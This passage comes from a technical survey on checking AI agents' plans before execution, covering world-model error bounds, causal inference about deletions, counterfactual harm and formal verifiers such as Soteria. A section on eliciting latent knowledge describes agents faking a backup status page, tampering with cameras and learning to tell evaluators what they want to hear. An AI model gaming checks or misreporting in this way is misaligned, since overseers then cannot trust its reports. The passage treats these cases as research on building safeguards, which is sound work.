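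Of the models described here, only language models cover almost any action an agent might take. Given a path containing "Dropbox", a language model may well predict that the deletion will spread to the server, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. It is much less likely to predict an effect that nothing in its input suggests, such as the one involving the colleague's nightly program. Li and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models often missed hidden knock-on effects of this kind in the systems of a simulated organisation.

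The methods can be combined. A dry run could list the files that would disappear, a written rule could add their synchronised copies to the list, and a language model could suggest what else might break. Li and colleagues consider such combinations of code and language models underexplored.

### How errors add up

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues has a short derivation, with e here for the error rate and T for the number of steps. Suppose that, whatever state a run has reached, the model's prediction of the next state differs from reality with probability at most e. The first prediction is then correct with probability at least 1 − e. If it is, the model and the real system are in the same state, so the second prediction is again correct with probability at least 1 − e, and both are correct with probability at least (1 − e)². After T steps,

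P(the predicted and real courses of events differ) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ.

For e = 0.005 and T = 40, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. The steps need not be independent, but e has to hold in every state the plan can reach, not just on average over test cases.

This limits any guarantee, because a checker sees only the model:

P(violation in reality) ≤ P(violation in the model) + 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ.

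If a 40-step plan never violates the specification in the model, the real risk is still only guaranteed to be at most 18 per cent. Guaranteeing the 0.1 per cent limit from the disk-space case would require e to be about one error in 40,000 steps. The real risk may be far lower than the bound, because the bound counts every error as a violation and most errors have nothing to do with the specification.

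The simulation lemma, a related result from reinforcement learning, limits how far a plan's predicted value can be from its real value. In its usual form, this limit grows with the square of the horizon, because the chance of having gone wrong by step t is roughly t × e, which adds up to about e × T²/2 over T steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some researchers ran their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual proof overcounts, because it lets the model misplace a new share of probability at every step until the total exceeds 100 per cent. The shortcut T × e has the same fault. For 300 steps at e = 0.005 it gives 150 per cent, while the bound above gives 78. However, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator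 Learning* (2026) points out that the dependence on the horizon is tight, so any improvement has to come from the model or how people use it rather than from better mathematics.

When states are positions or temperatures, the size of an error matters as well as its probability. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if each step adds an error of at most Δ, and the system multiplies existing differences by at most K, the error after n steps is at most

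Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

If a model's predictions for a robot arm add an error of 1 millimetre per step, and K is 0.5 because a controller keeps pulling the arm back towards its target, the total error stays below 2 millimetres. After 40 steps, the total can reach 40 millimetres with K = 1 and about 440 millimetres with K = 1.1. Earlier errors therefore shrink in systems that correct themselves and grow rapidly in systems that amplify small differences. Errors can also disappear when a model predicts the state of a computer. If it mispredicts the contents of a temporary file and the plan later deletes that file, the predicted and real states are the same again.

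Observation also removes errors. If the agent checks the real state after every five steps and the model restarts from there, errors can build up over only five steps, and the bound for each prediction falls from 18 to 2.5 per cent. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), the researchers planted a false fact in a model's predicted state. The false fact persisted when the model fed each prediction into the next, but its effect faded otherwise. Observation helps only if it comes before a step that can't be undone, so a 40-step plan that deletes the directory at step 38 should check the backup again at step 37. A monitor handles stopping the run when prediction and observation differ.

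There is also reason to expect e to be worse in use than in testing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner that searches for the best predicted result can choose plans because the model is wrong about them. Suppose a model mistakenly passes one in 100 unacceptable plans. If an agent keeps submitting new unacceptable plans until one passes, and the model's mistakes are independent, the chance that one passes within 100 attempts is 63 per cent. The paper lists several remedies and concludes that none eliminates compounding errors.

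### What tests of learned models have found

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test on text in *From Word to World*. They recorded GPT-4o acting in four text environments, with 40,000 runs in each of three and 70,000 in the fourth, and added a public set of 160,000 tool calls. They then trained two small language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to predict the next response. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. For comparison, they prompted seven larger models with no examples or three.

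| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (school science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to many tools) | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching can mark a correct prediction wrong where the same state can be worded in different ways, as in TextWorld, and the prompted models date from 2025. The ranking still makes sense, because small worlds with fixed rules are easy to learn. About 20,000 runs were enough for them, while accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 examples. Under the bound, the chance of a difference is at most 5 per cent over 40 steps at the ALFWorld error rate, and at most 69 per cent over five steps at the WebShop rate.

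The researchers also let agents act entirely inside the trained model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the three rule-based environments, the replayed actions succeeded 91 to 96 per cent as often as actions chosen in the real environment. In WebShop the figure was 67 per cent, largely because the model could not reproduce search results. The GPT-4o agent's figure there was 56 per cent, but it rose to nearly 100 per cent when the run began with real search results.

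For checking plans, the differences between agents matter more than the averages. In TextWorld, every run by the weak agent GPT-4o-mini succeeded inside the model, but only 69 per cent of the same action sequences succeeded in reality. A checker relying on that model would have approved all of them. The GPT-5 agent's runs all succeeded in both. *From Word to World* attributes the gap to weaker agents doing things that the training runs, all by GPT-4o, did not contain. In a smaller experiment in SciWorld, adding training runs by other agents raised GPT-4o-mini's relative success rate from 49 to 81 per cent. The lack of data on unusual actions is a problem for safety because those are the actions that most need checking. In WebShop, letting agents simulate the checkout before paying improved their results, but this does not show whether predicting risks leads to better decisions in general.

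Maes and colleagues tested models that predict from images. In their main task, Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, choosing its movements by trying them out in the model. One model, LeWM, succeeded 94 per cent of the time under conditions close to the training data. In a separate robustness test, it succeeded in 50.8 per cent of trials with nothing altered, but in only 6 to 26 per cent when the researchers changed the colour, size or shape of a single element. The lowest rate came from changing the background colour, which has no effect on how the block moves. A second model, PLDM, dropped just as sharply except when the agent's shape changed, where it succeeded 52 per cent of the time. A third, DINO-WM, succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials with nothing altered and lost little in several of the tests.

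They also compared prediction error with success on 256 runs in each of four settings, from familiar to very unfamiliar. Errors rose as the settings became less familiar. But within each setting, successful and failed runs had largely the same range of errors, so a low prediction error was little help in predicting whether the plan would work.

This happens because the error averages over everything in the state, while a plan may depend on one detail. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in text, where a predicted shop page can be almost identical to the real one but lack the product the agent was supposed to buy. Wang and colleagues propose counting an error as "decision critical" only if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is allowed or which plan ranks as safest. In the deletion example, a wrong file date is harmless but a wrong entry for the backup is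 critical, even though each is one wrong field out of thousands.

### Testing a model before relying on it

The basic test uses held-out transitions, which are recorded steps not used in training. They should come from different sources than the training data, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The tester should report results separately for each type of action, because a model may predict the effects of listing files well but those of deleting files poorly. The tester should also vary the number of steps. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for reporting success at one fixed horizon without showing how it declines as the horizon grows. The decline can be sudden. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100-step recordings of robot tasks through several models. One model's predictions began to go substantially wrong at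 step 50 in several recordings, and by step 100 they were severely corrupted for all three recordings from the long-task set, so a test that stopped at 40 steps might have missed the problem.

A standard statistical rule gives the number of transitions needed. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that e is below 0.005 therefore takes about 600 tests without a mistake. Showing that it is below one in 40,000, the rate required for the 0.1 per cent guarantee, takes about 120,000. Both figures assume that the tests resemble the situations in which the agent will use the model. Held-out data from the same logs also contain the logs' biases, including misleading patterns of cause and effect.

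Testers need to measure a model's accuracy on harmful cases separately. Of the 1,000 deletions in the earlier example, 20 would have destroyed the only copy of some data, so a model that always predicts "no loss" would be right 98 per cent of the time but useless as a safeguard. Real logs contain few disasters, so testers have to produce some. With software, they can do this safely in a copy of the system. Li and colleagues mention a system, CLI-Gym, that creates practice tasks by running destructive commands in a healthy copy of a command-line environment. The same method could produce a test set of harmful deletions.

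If the model gives probabilities, they should be calibrated, so that about 5 per cent of the deletions it rates as having a 5 per cent risk of loss do cause a loss. This is easy to check for large risks but hard for the small ones that matter most. Among 1,000 deletions with a predicted risk of 0.1 per cent, one loss is expected, and a tester who sees none or two learns very little. Wang and colleagues note that calibration can also fail in new surroundings. A model that passed on one company's servers therefore needs to be tested again on the next company's.

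No test covers every state, so the checker must also recognise unfamiliar ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common approach of training several models and comparing their predictions. If the predictions differ, that suggests the models are extrapolating beyond their data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are reliable, because models trained on the same records can all make the same mistake.

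A cautious checker treats every unknown fact as it treated the unconfirmed backup, and requires the plan to be acceptable whether the fact is true or false. This is practical only where the agent can easily look up what it doesn't know, as it can by comparing two directories, which takes a few minutes and changes nothing.

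## What the model must know about cause and effect

A world model can predict held-out records very well and still wrongly predict the results of an agent's action. The records come from cases where certain people acted for certain reasons. If an agent takes the same action for different reasons, the results can be quite different.

### A misleading log

Suppose a company's log shows that operators deleted 1,000 directories last year and that 20 of the deletions destroyed data. A model trained on this log will estimate that a deletion has a 2 per cent chance of destroying data. But the operators looked for a backup before they deleted anything, and 980 of the 1,000 directories had one. Across the company, only 60 per cent of directories have a backup. An agent that deletes directories without looking will therefore lose data 40 per cent of the time, twenty times the rate in the log.

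The full counts make this easier to follow. Say the company has 5,000 directories, and a deletion destroys data whenever there is no backup.

| | With a backup | Without a backup | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directories | 3,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Directories the operators deleted | 980 | 20 | 2% |

The 2 per cent figure is the right estimate of the chance of a loss when all we know is that an operator has deleted a directory, because the deletion is itself evidence of a backup. A deletion by an agent that never checked for one provides no such evidence, so the estimate does not apply to it, and a longer log would not fix this.

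### Observing and intervening

Causal inference has a notation for the difference between observing an action and forcing it. P(loss | delete) is the chance of a loss given that we observe a deletion. P(loss | do(delete)) is the chance of a loss if someone forces the deletion, regardless of what would normally cause it. The do-operator comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state the general rule for computing such probabilities. It starts from a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here, one arrow runs from backup to deletion, because the operators looked, and both backup and deletion have arrows to loss. The joint probability is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

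P(backup, delete, loss) = P(backup) × P(delete | backup) × P(loss | delete, backup).

Forcing a deletion removes the middle factor, since backups no longer influence the decision, and leaves the other two as they were. Summing over the two possible values of b, backup and no backup, gives

P(loss | do(delete)) = Σ P(loss | delete, b) P(b).

This is back-door adjustment. The back door is the path that runs from deletion backwards to backup and then on to loss, and it is what makes deletions look safer in the log than they are. With the company's numbers,

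P(loss | do(delete)) = 0 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.40 = 0.40.

The observed frequency uses the same two loss rates, but weights them by how common backups were among the directories that operators chose to delete:

P(loss | delete) = 0 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.02.

Once the factors are separate, a checker can also rate ways of acting that don't appear in the log. For example, an agent that looks for a backup but gets the answer wrong 5 per cent of the time would correctly delete 57 per cent of all directories and wrongly delete 2 per cent, so about 3.4 per cent of its deletions would destroy data.

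### What the data must contain

A causal quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If the log does not record backups, the 40 per cent loss rate is not identified. A second company could have backups for 98 per cent of its directories and operators who delete at random. Its log would also show 1,000 deletions and 20 losses, but a careless agent would cause a loss in 2 per cent of its deletions there and 40 per cent at the first company. No amount of training on the two logs could reveal which company is which. More generally, Richens and Everitt cite a theorem that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

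Adjustment works only if the log records everything that influenced both the decision and the result. Suppose one backup in ten is out of date. The operators could tell which ones and left those directories alone, but the log does not record which they were. The formula still gives a loss rate of 40 per cent, but the agent will also lose data in a tenth of the directories that have a backup, so the true rate is 46 per cent. The log must also include deletions of directories with and without backups. If the operators had never deleted a directory without a backup, someone would have to supply the loss rate for those directories from knowledge of how file systems work. That is easy for file systems but might not be for a drug or a power grid.

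The share of directories with a backup must also hold for the directories the agent will delete. If the agent chooses large directories, and only 30 per cent of those have a backup, the risk of loss is 70 per cent. The analysis must not adjust for consequences of the action, such as an incident report filed after a loss, because that hides part of the effect being measured.

A randomised trial removes the need to know what influenced the operators. The company could pick 200 directories at random, move them to a holding area as if they were gone, and count how many have no usable copy elsewhere. If the count is 80, an estimated 40 per cent of directories have no usable copy elsewhere, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 47. Because the choice is random, nothing else influences which directories are picked, including causes nobody has thought of, such as the outdated backups.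 The result is an average, so it is of little use for judging any single directory.

In a staged roll-out, the agent works on a few servers first and on more only if losses stay low. This tests how the agent actually behaves, including which directories it chooses. But if administrators start with their best-kept servers, the first stage will look too good for the same reason the log did. Choosing the first servers at random avoids this. Some effects also appear only at full scale, such as when many agents fill the same backup server at once.

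The dry run from the previous section is an intervention as well, so the operators' habits do not distort its result.

A model that has to learn from recordings benefits from knowing the causal structure mainly when part of the situation is hidden. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned models with and without the correct causal graph. The graph did not improve results outside the training conditions when the models could observe everything, but it limited the spread of errors when they could observe only part of the situation. Learning the structure from correlated, low-level sensor readings with few interventions proved practically intractable. If people supply the causal model instead, a checker can use it to rate an agent's behaviour under a stated change of conditions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026)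 does this by treating each change as an intervention on the model.

### World models inside capable agents

Perhaps nobody needs to build the causal model, because a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned one. Several theorems support a version of this claim.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score. The environment then changes: a variable is fixed at some value or shifted by a constant, or one of several such changes happens at random. The agent is told what changed and must decide well without retraining. They prove that, for almost all such environments, the agent's best decisions under all these changes determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences the score. The proof chooses between two changes at random and varies the probability of each to find where the best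 decision switches. Each switching point reveals a fact about the underlying probabilities, and enough of these facts determine the whole model. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the recovered model has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may lack some weak causal links.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the agent's decision does not change anything the score depends on. A diagnosis meets the second condition because naming a disease does not alter it, but deleting a directory violates it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, which is the case that matters for checking actions.

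Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals and leave the environment alone. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, written in temporal logic. The agent has failure rate f if, for every goal of this length, its chance of success is at least 1 − f times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

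|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))).

The method offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a command works with unknown probability P. One goal is to press button A and then have the command work at most k times in n attempts. The other is to press button B and then have it work more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result, so it switches buttons when k is close to nP.

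For P = 0.4, n = 100 and f = 0.1, the bound is about 7 percentage points. For a rare event with P = 0.001, it is about 0.5 points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned the probabilities of rare accidents, which a safety check needs most. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only goals for the very next step need no model at all. In their experiments, on an environment with 20 states and five actions, the guarantee did not apply because agents failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average.

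The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and its rules never change, and that the agent observes it fully, does not randomise, and can get from every state to every other. The last assumption excludes irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of the results, so the theorem does not cover the disk-space case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions of full observation and a non-random agent, provided the failure rate is below one half, but still assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other.

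Even where the theorem applies, the recovered model predicts what follows an action but doesn't show which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. If a full disk and a failed backup always appear in the same step, the model will predict both without showing whether freeing space would let the backup succeed. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

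Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, attack the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that an agent that is less than perfect, and whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state, falls below any fixed standard once goals are long enough. They therefore certify single transitions, meaning the step from one state to another under one action. For a transition on which the agent passes a set of specially built goals with failure rate f below one half, the error is at most

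1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2f)) + f P(1 − P) / (1 − 2f).

With the same numbers as before, this is about 3.6 points instead of 7. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so the older bound is tighter for very long goals.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent took near-optimal routes to fetch the key and open the door, but when sent to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. For the disk-space case, this result suggests testing only whether the agent knows what the comparison and the delete command do, not what it knows about the rest of the server.

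### What a separate checker gains

These theorems are about what an agent's policy contains, and they do not give a checker access to the agent's model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting that model and using it to verify plans, because the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. This is attractive, but extraction takes a series of queries for every possible transition. Even an environment with 20 states and five actions allows 2,000 transitions, and a file server has too many to list.

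A checker that uses a model extracted from the agent also takes on the agent's mistakes. A model extracted from the agent that mistook junctions for ordinary folders would presumably have contained the same error. The certification procedure of Lu and colleagues avoids this only by using outside knowledge, since it compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability or a reliable estimate of it. They prove that behaviour alone is not enough, because where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent.

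The agent also may not act on what it has learned. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent's model could accurately predict that the results will disappear, and the agent could still delete them because its goal is to free up space.

The converse theorem in Richens and Everitt is more directly useful to a checker. A causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the best decisions for any score defined on its variables, and small errors in the model cause proportionally small losses. So a checker with a good causal model can judge plans by a specification the agent has never seen. The model still has to come from measurement, trials or expert knowledge. If several causal models fit the evidence, the checker can average over them or require a plan to pass under each.

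### Harm as a comparison

A model that knows only the effects of interventions can predict how often a loss will follow an action, but not how often the action will cause harm. Harm depends on what would have happened to the same person, or the same files, without the action. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but treatment 1 kills nobody. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its rate of harm is 10 per cent.

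A randomised trial cannot measure how many patients a treatment harms, meaning those who would recover without it but not with it, because no patient can be both treated and left untreated. Suppose that trials of two treatments each find 80 per cent recovery with treatment and 50 per cent without. Those results fit any rate of harm from 0 to 20 per cent, and the rate may differ between the two treatments. Narrowing the range to a single figure requires a model of how each treatment works.

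Richens, Beard and Thompson define harm relative to a default action. Let U(y) be the value of outcome y to the person affected. Leaving out context, the harm of action a with outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(the default would have led to y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

summed over the outcomes y* that the default might have had. Benefit is the same with the difference reversed. An action's expected gain over the default is then its expected benefit minus its expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Anyone who looks only at the total will be indifferent between them.

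A limit on the predicted probability of a violation has the same weakness. Suppose a disk has a 50 per cent chance of failing tonight, and an agent proposes to copy its files elsewhere, which would cut the risk of loss to 10 per cent. Under a limit of 0.1 per cent, the checker would block the plan, although doing nothing is far riskier. A limit on harm would allow the plan as long as copying does not destroy files that would otherwise have survived.

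Richens, Beard and Thompson prove that penalising harmful actions in the score does not work in general without counterfactuals. Their result covers any score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. If outcomes matter enough to the user and there are at least two alternatives to the default, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a needlessly harmful action score best, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would serve the user at least as well with less harm.

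Taking harm into account need not mean giving up much benefit. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, built from randomised trials, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the treatment effect by only 2 per cent.

A serious objection is that the answer depends on the default. If an agent notices the failing disk and does nothing, it has caused no harm compared with inaction, but considerable harm compared with what a careful administrator would have done. Richens, Beard and Thompson let the default be any action or policy, such as standard medical practice. This is sensible, but someone must then decide what the owner of the files could reasonably expect before anyone can calculate harm. The side-effect penalties described earlier depend similarly on their baseline.

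### Good readings without good results

A causal model can also accurately predict the wrong variable. Suppose the specification requires the backup server's status page to read "complete" before the agent deletes anything. Plan A runs the backup, which works 95 per cent of the time, and the page then shows the result correctly. Plan B instead writes "complete" into the file behind the page.

| | Chance that the page reads "complete" | Chance that a copy exists |
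|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 95% | 95% |
| Plan B | 100% | 0% |

A checker that predicts the page perfectly will rank plan B higher. In the causal graph, the page has two causes, the copy and the agent's own editing, but the specification covers only the page itself.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem for powerful systems. People train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. The task is to tell whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay there or that someone will make it appear to stay there. The model may well represent the tampering internally, since it has to work out what the cameras will show, but it outputs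 only the images.

The theorems about agents don't help here. Cifuentes notes that his result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world. If the goals concern only observations, an agent can pursue them perfectly without knowing the state of the world, most obviously when every state looks the same.

The obvious remedy is to ask the system what it believes. Training a capable system to answer honestly, even about variables that the people asking cannot observe, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the most probable one according to the system's own model. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. Rewards during training are based on the evaluator's best guess, so the two systems receive the same reward whenever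 the evaluator is right.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then every system that gets the best possible reward is an evaluation simulator. This result relies on the assumptions of Richens and Everitt, including that the system's answers do not change the environment. Friedl and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for the more favourable case in which the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method does not distinguish between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. For example, a system trained on code that engineers label correctly may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what an engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has a flaw too subtle for the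 engineer to find.

The theorem shows only what may happen and gives no probability. It does not rule out training that favours honest systems for some other reason, such as feedback based on the system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. They also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes their problem easier than the real one.

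For ordinary software, the specification can often avoid the problem by referring to the backup copy instead of the status page. The checker can then restore a few randomly chosen files from the backup and compare them with the originals. This test is useful only if the agent can't alter the backup server, the comparison program or the choice of files.

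## Checking a complete plan or program before any of it runs

Given a specification and a world model, a checker can examine a whole plan before the agent takes its first step. The work this takes depends on the plan's form. A fixed list of actions needs only a single pass, but a program that loops over inputs not known in advance may need a mathematical proof.

### Stepping through a list of actions

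The simplest checker goes through the plan one action at a time, testing each action's preconditions and then updating the list of facts with its effects. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. VAL, a program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004, does this for plans written in PDDL, and researchers still use it to grade plans. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) works the same way but first tests whether every line of the plan is a well-formed action.

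Suppose an agent has to stop a database before it can delete a directory that the database uses. The agent's goal is to end with the directory deleted and the database running.

| Action | Precondition | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Database running, directory on disk |
| Stop the database | Database running | Database stopped, directory on disk |
| Delete the directory | Database stopped, directory on disk | Database stopped, directory gone |
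| Start the database | Database stopped | Database running, directory gone |

The plan passes the check. Without its first action, it would fail at the deletion, and the checker could report which precondition was unmet. If only the last action were missing, every precondition would still hold, but the plan would not reach the goal.

A plan that passes can still be unacceptable. The table includes nothing about a backup, so the plan is valid even if it deletes the only copy of the data. To enforce the rule G copy, the checker must also test every state in the right-hand column for a surviving copy. This adds one test per step, which takes almost no computation.

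Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a checker of this kind for simulated household robots. It has about 250 lines of code, calls no language model and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan. One rule is that a robot must find an object and have an empty hand before picking the object up. When the researchers added the checker to several planners, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by up to 11 percentage points. This measure does not rely on the checker's own verdicts, because the simulator determines separately whether each step works. The gain was smallest, at 2 points, for SAGE's own planner, which already uses the checker while it writes plans. On the standard set of tasks, SAGE only tied with strong competitors at completing goals, largely because all of them solved the same 52 per cent.

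When a step fails in SAGE, a language model rewrites only the rest of that step's sub-goal, and the same checker tests the new steps. This recovered from failures as reliably as rewriting the whole remaining plan, which took 2.4 to 3.3 times as many model calls.

These checks depend on correct rules. In *PSALM-V*, Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the preconditions and effects of actions in a simulated household in one attempt. Their rules scored 71 and 76, where 100 is a perfect match with the true rules, yet plans based on them succeeded in none of the tasks. Rules that a system learned by trying actions and revising after each failure scored 91, and plans based on those rules succeeded 74 per cent of the time. A checker with mostly correct rules is likely to have similar trouble, because one invented precondition is enough to make it reject every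 plan that uses the action, and one missing precondition lets it accept impossible plans.

### Branches and model checking

An agent that doesn't know whether a backup exists needs a plan with a branch, such as "compare the directory with its backup, delete the directory if they match, otherwise ask". Ten such branches in a row make 1,024 possible paths. A checker can keep a symbolic state, a formula describing every situation possible at a given point in the plan, instead of following each path separately. After a successful comparison, the formula includes the condition that the backup server has a copy, which covers every directory for which that is true. Where two branches meet again, the checker joins their formulas with "or".

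A model checker explores all the states that the plan and its surroundings can reach together, and looks for one that breaks a rule. If the plan in the disk-space case is only to delete the directory, the model checker finds the path where no backup exists and the deletion leaves no copy, and returns it as a counterexample. The counterexample shows the agent which events its plan didn't allow for. However, each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 facts can produce about a million.

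VeriPlan (Lee, Porfirio et al., 2025) checks schedules written by a language model. It translates the user's constraints into temporal logic and uses the PRISM model checker to test the schedule against them. He et al. point out that VeriPlan's plans are sequences without branches, and that nothing enforces the constraints once a plan is running. They designed their own system, Soteria, to fill both gaps.

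### A cancellation plan in Soteria

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and it must first check that nobody has flown any of the flights. A language model writes the plan as a set of states. Each state performs at most one action, and where the plan branches, a condition called a guard determines the next state.

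| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetch the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Calculate the hours since booking, hrs | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |

It looks sensible, but the plan never checks whether anyone has flown.

Soteria works out the symbolic state Σ at each point. If Q₁ and Q₂ are what the contracts of the lookup tool and the hours tool guarantee, then

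Σ(CHECK_RULES) = Q₁ ∧ Q₂
Σ(DO_CANCEL) = Q₁ ∧ Q₂ ∧ hrs ≤ 24.

From these it generates logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove each one automatically. One group concerns tool contracts. Whatever is known at DO_CANCEL must imply the precondition P of the cancellation tool:

Σ(DO_CANCEL) ⇒ P.

Another group ensures that the plan can't get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must be true:

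Σ(CHECK_RULES) ⇒ (hrs ≤ 24 ∨ hrs > 24).

This holds here. If the model had written hrs > 48 for the other branch, the agent would have had no branch to take for a booking made 30 hours ago, and the check would have failed.

The flown-status rule is about history, which the present state does not show. Soteria therefore adds a log for each tool that the rules mention. The log records the step number, inputs and result of every call, and exists only for the purposes of the proof. At both end states, DONE and NOT_PERMITTED, Dafny must prove that

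for every cancellation i there is a flown-status check j with
step(j) < step(i), reservation(j) = reservation(i) and result(j) = "not flown".

On the path to NOT_PERMITTED the agent cancels nothing, so the condition holds. On the path to DONE the cancellation log has one entry but the log of flown-status checks is empty, so no suitable j exists and the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and it reports to the model which rule the plan would break.

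The model repairs the plan by adding a state CHECK_FLOWN between LOOKUP and CHECK_AGE. The new state calls the tool and stops the plan unless the result is "not flown", because the condition requires that result. Every path to DONE then includes a check with that result before the cancellation, and the proof succeeds.

Soteria allows a model up to eight retries. If no plan passes every check, Soteria proceeds with the one that came closest and relies on a monitor, which tests each tool call against the same rules just before the call runs. The model can also build plans from ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. The Dafny verifier has already checked these sub-plans, so the proof of the larger plan needs only their contracts, which state what each sub-plan requires and guarantees. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 38 of 60 planning rounds ended in a fully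 verified plan without sub-plans, compared with 65 of 68 with them.

The proofs assume that the tool contracts describe the tools correctly, and they require plans without loops. If a tool returns something its contract rules out, Soteria aborts the run because the proof was based on a false description.

### How well Soteria worked

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and command lines. They compared it with four alternatives: the bare model with the policy in its instructions; NeMo Guardrails, which has a language model judge each action; and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which both check actions against formal rules as the agent proposes them. The table gives the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly and without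 any violation, for the best alternative and for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Soteria's conformance, the share of tasks without any violation, was 100 per cent in all twelve cases. No alternative scored above 93 per cent, and in one of the cases with that score, AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, the agent completed no tasks safely.

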